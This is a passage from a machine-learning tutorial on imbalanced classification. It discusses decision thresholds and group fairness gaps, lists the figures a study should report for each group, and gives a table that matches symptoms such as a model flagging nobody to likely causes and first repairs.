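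Going back to a threshold of 0.5 would remove the gap, but only because the model would identify nobody in either group. If a missed positive is as bad as 20 false alarms, the 0.048 threshold is much better than 0.5 for each group. Better features for group B would narrow the gap by addressing its cause. Separate thresholds or a recall floor could also narrow it, but would cause more false alarms in group B.

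A study that reports only the gap would make this repair look like a failure. To let readers judge it, a study should give the following for each group:

- the number of test rows and the number of positives among them
- the four counts in the confusion matrix, from which readers can work out the predicted-positive rate, recall, false positive rate and precision
- the threshold, and which rows the researchers used to choose it
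- AUROC and average precision, next to the prevalence
- the average score next to the share of positives, as a basic check of calibration
- an interval for recall, which will be wide when positives are few
- the number of random seeds, and how many of them produced a model that flagged nobody

The same figures for M0 should appear alongside, with undefined values left blank.

### From symptom to first repair

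The repairs in the table are for cases where predicting only the majority class is unwanted. If no row's risk exceeds the cost-based threshold, flagging none is correct and no repair is needed.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores vary and AUROC is well above 0.5, but no score reaches the threshold | The default threshold | Choose a threshold from costs or on validation rows |
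| All scores are near π, but a baseline model finds a signal | Training is stuck on the plateau or ended there | Start the output bias at the prevalence, stop on loss and train for longer, then try class weights |
| The network cannot fit 100 balanced rows | A fault in the data, code or learning rate | Fix the fault before changing the class balance |
| AUROC is near 1 on training rows and near 0.5 on test rows | Overfitting to a few positives | Use a smaller network or more regularisation, and collect more positives |
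| Only some seeds collapse | Sensitivity to the starting weights | Lower the learning rate and select runs by validation loss |
| Every model has an AUROC near 0.5 | Uninformative features or wrong labels | Check the labels, then look for better features |
| The average score is far from the prevalence | Class weights, resampling or a change of population | Correct the scores with w, or recalibrate on fresh rows |
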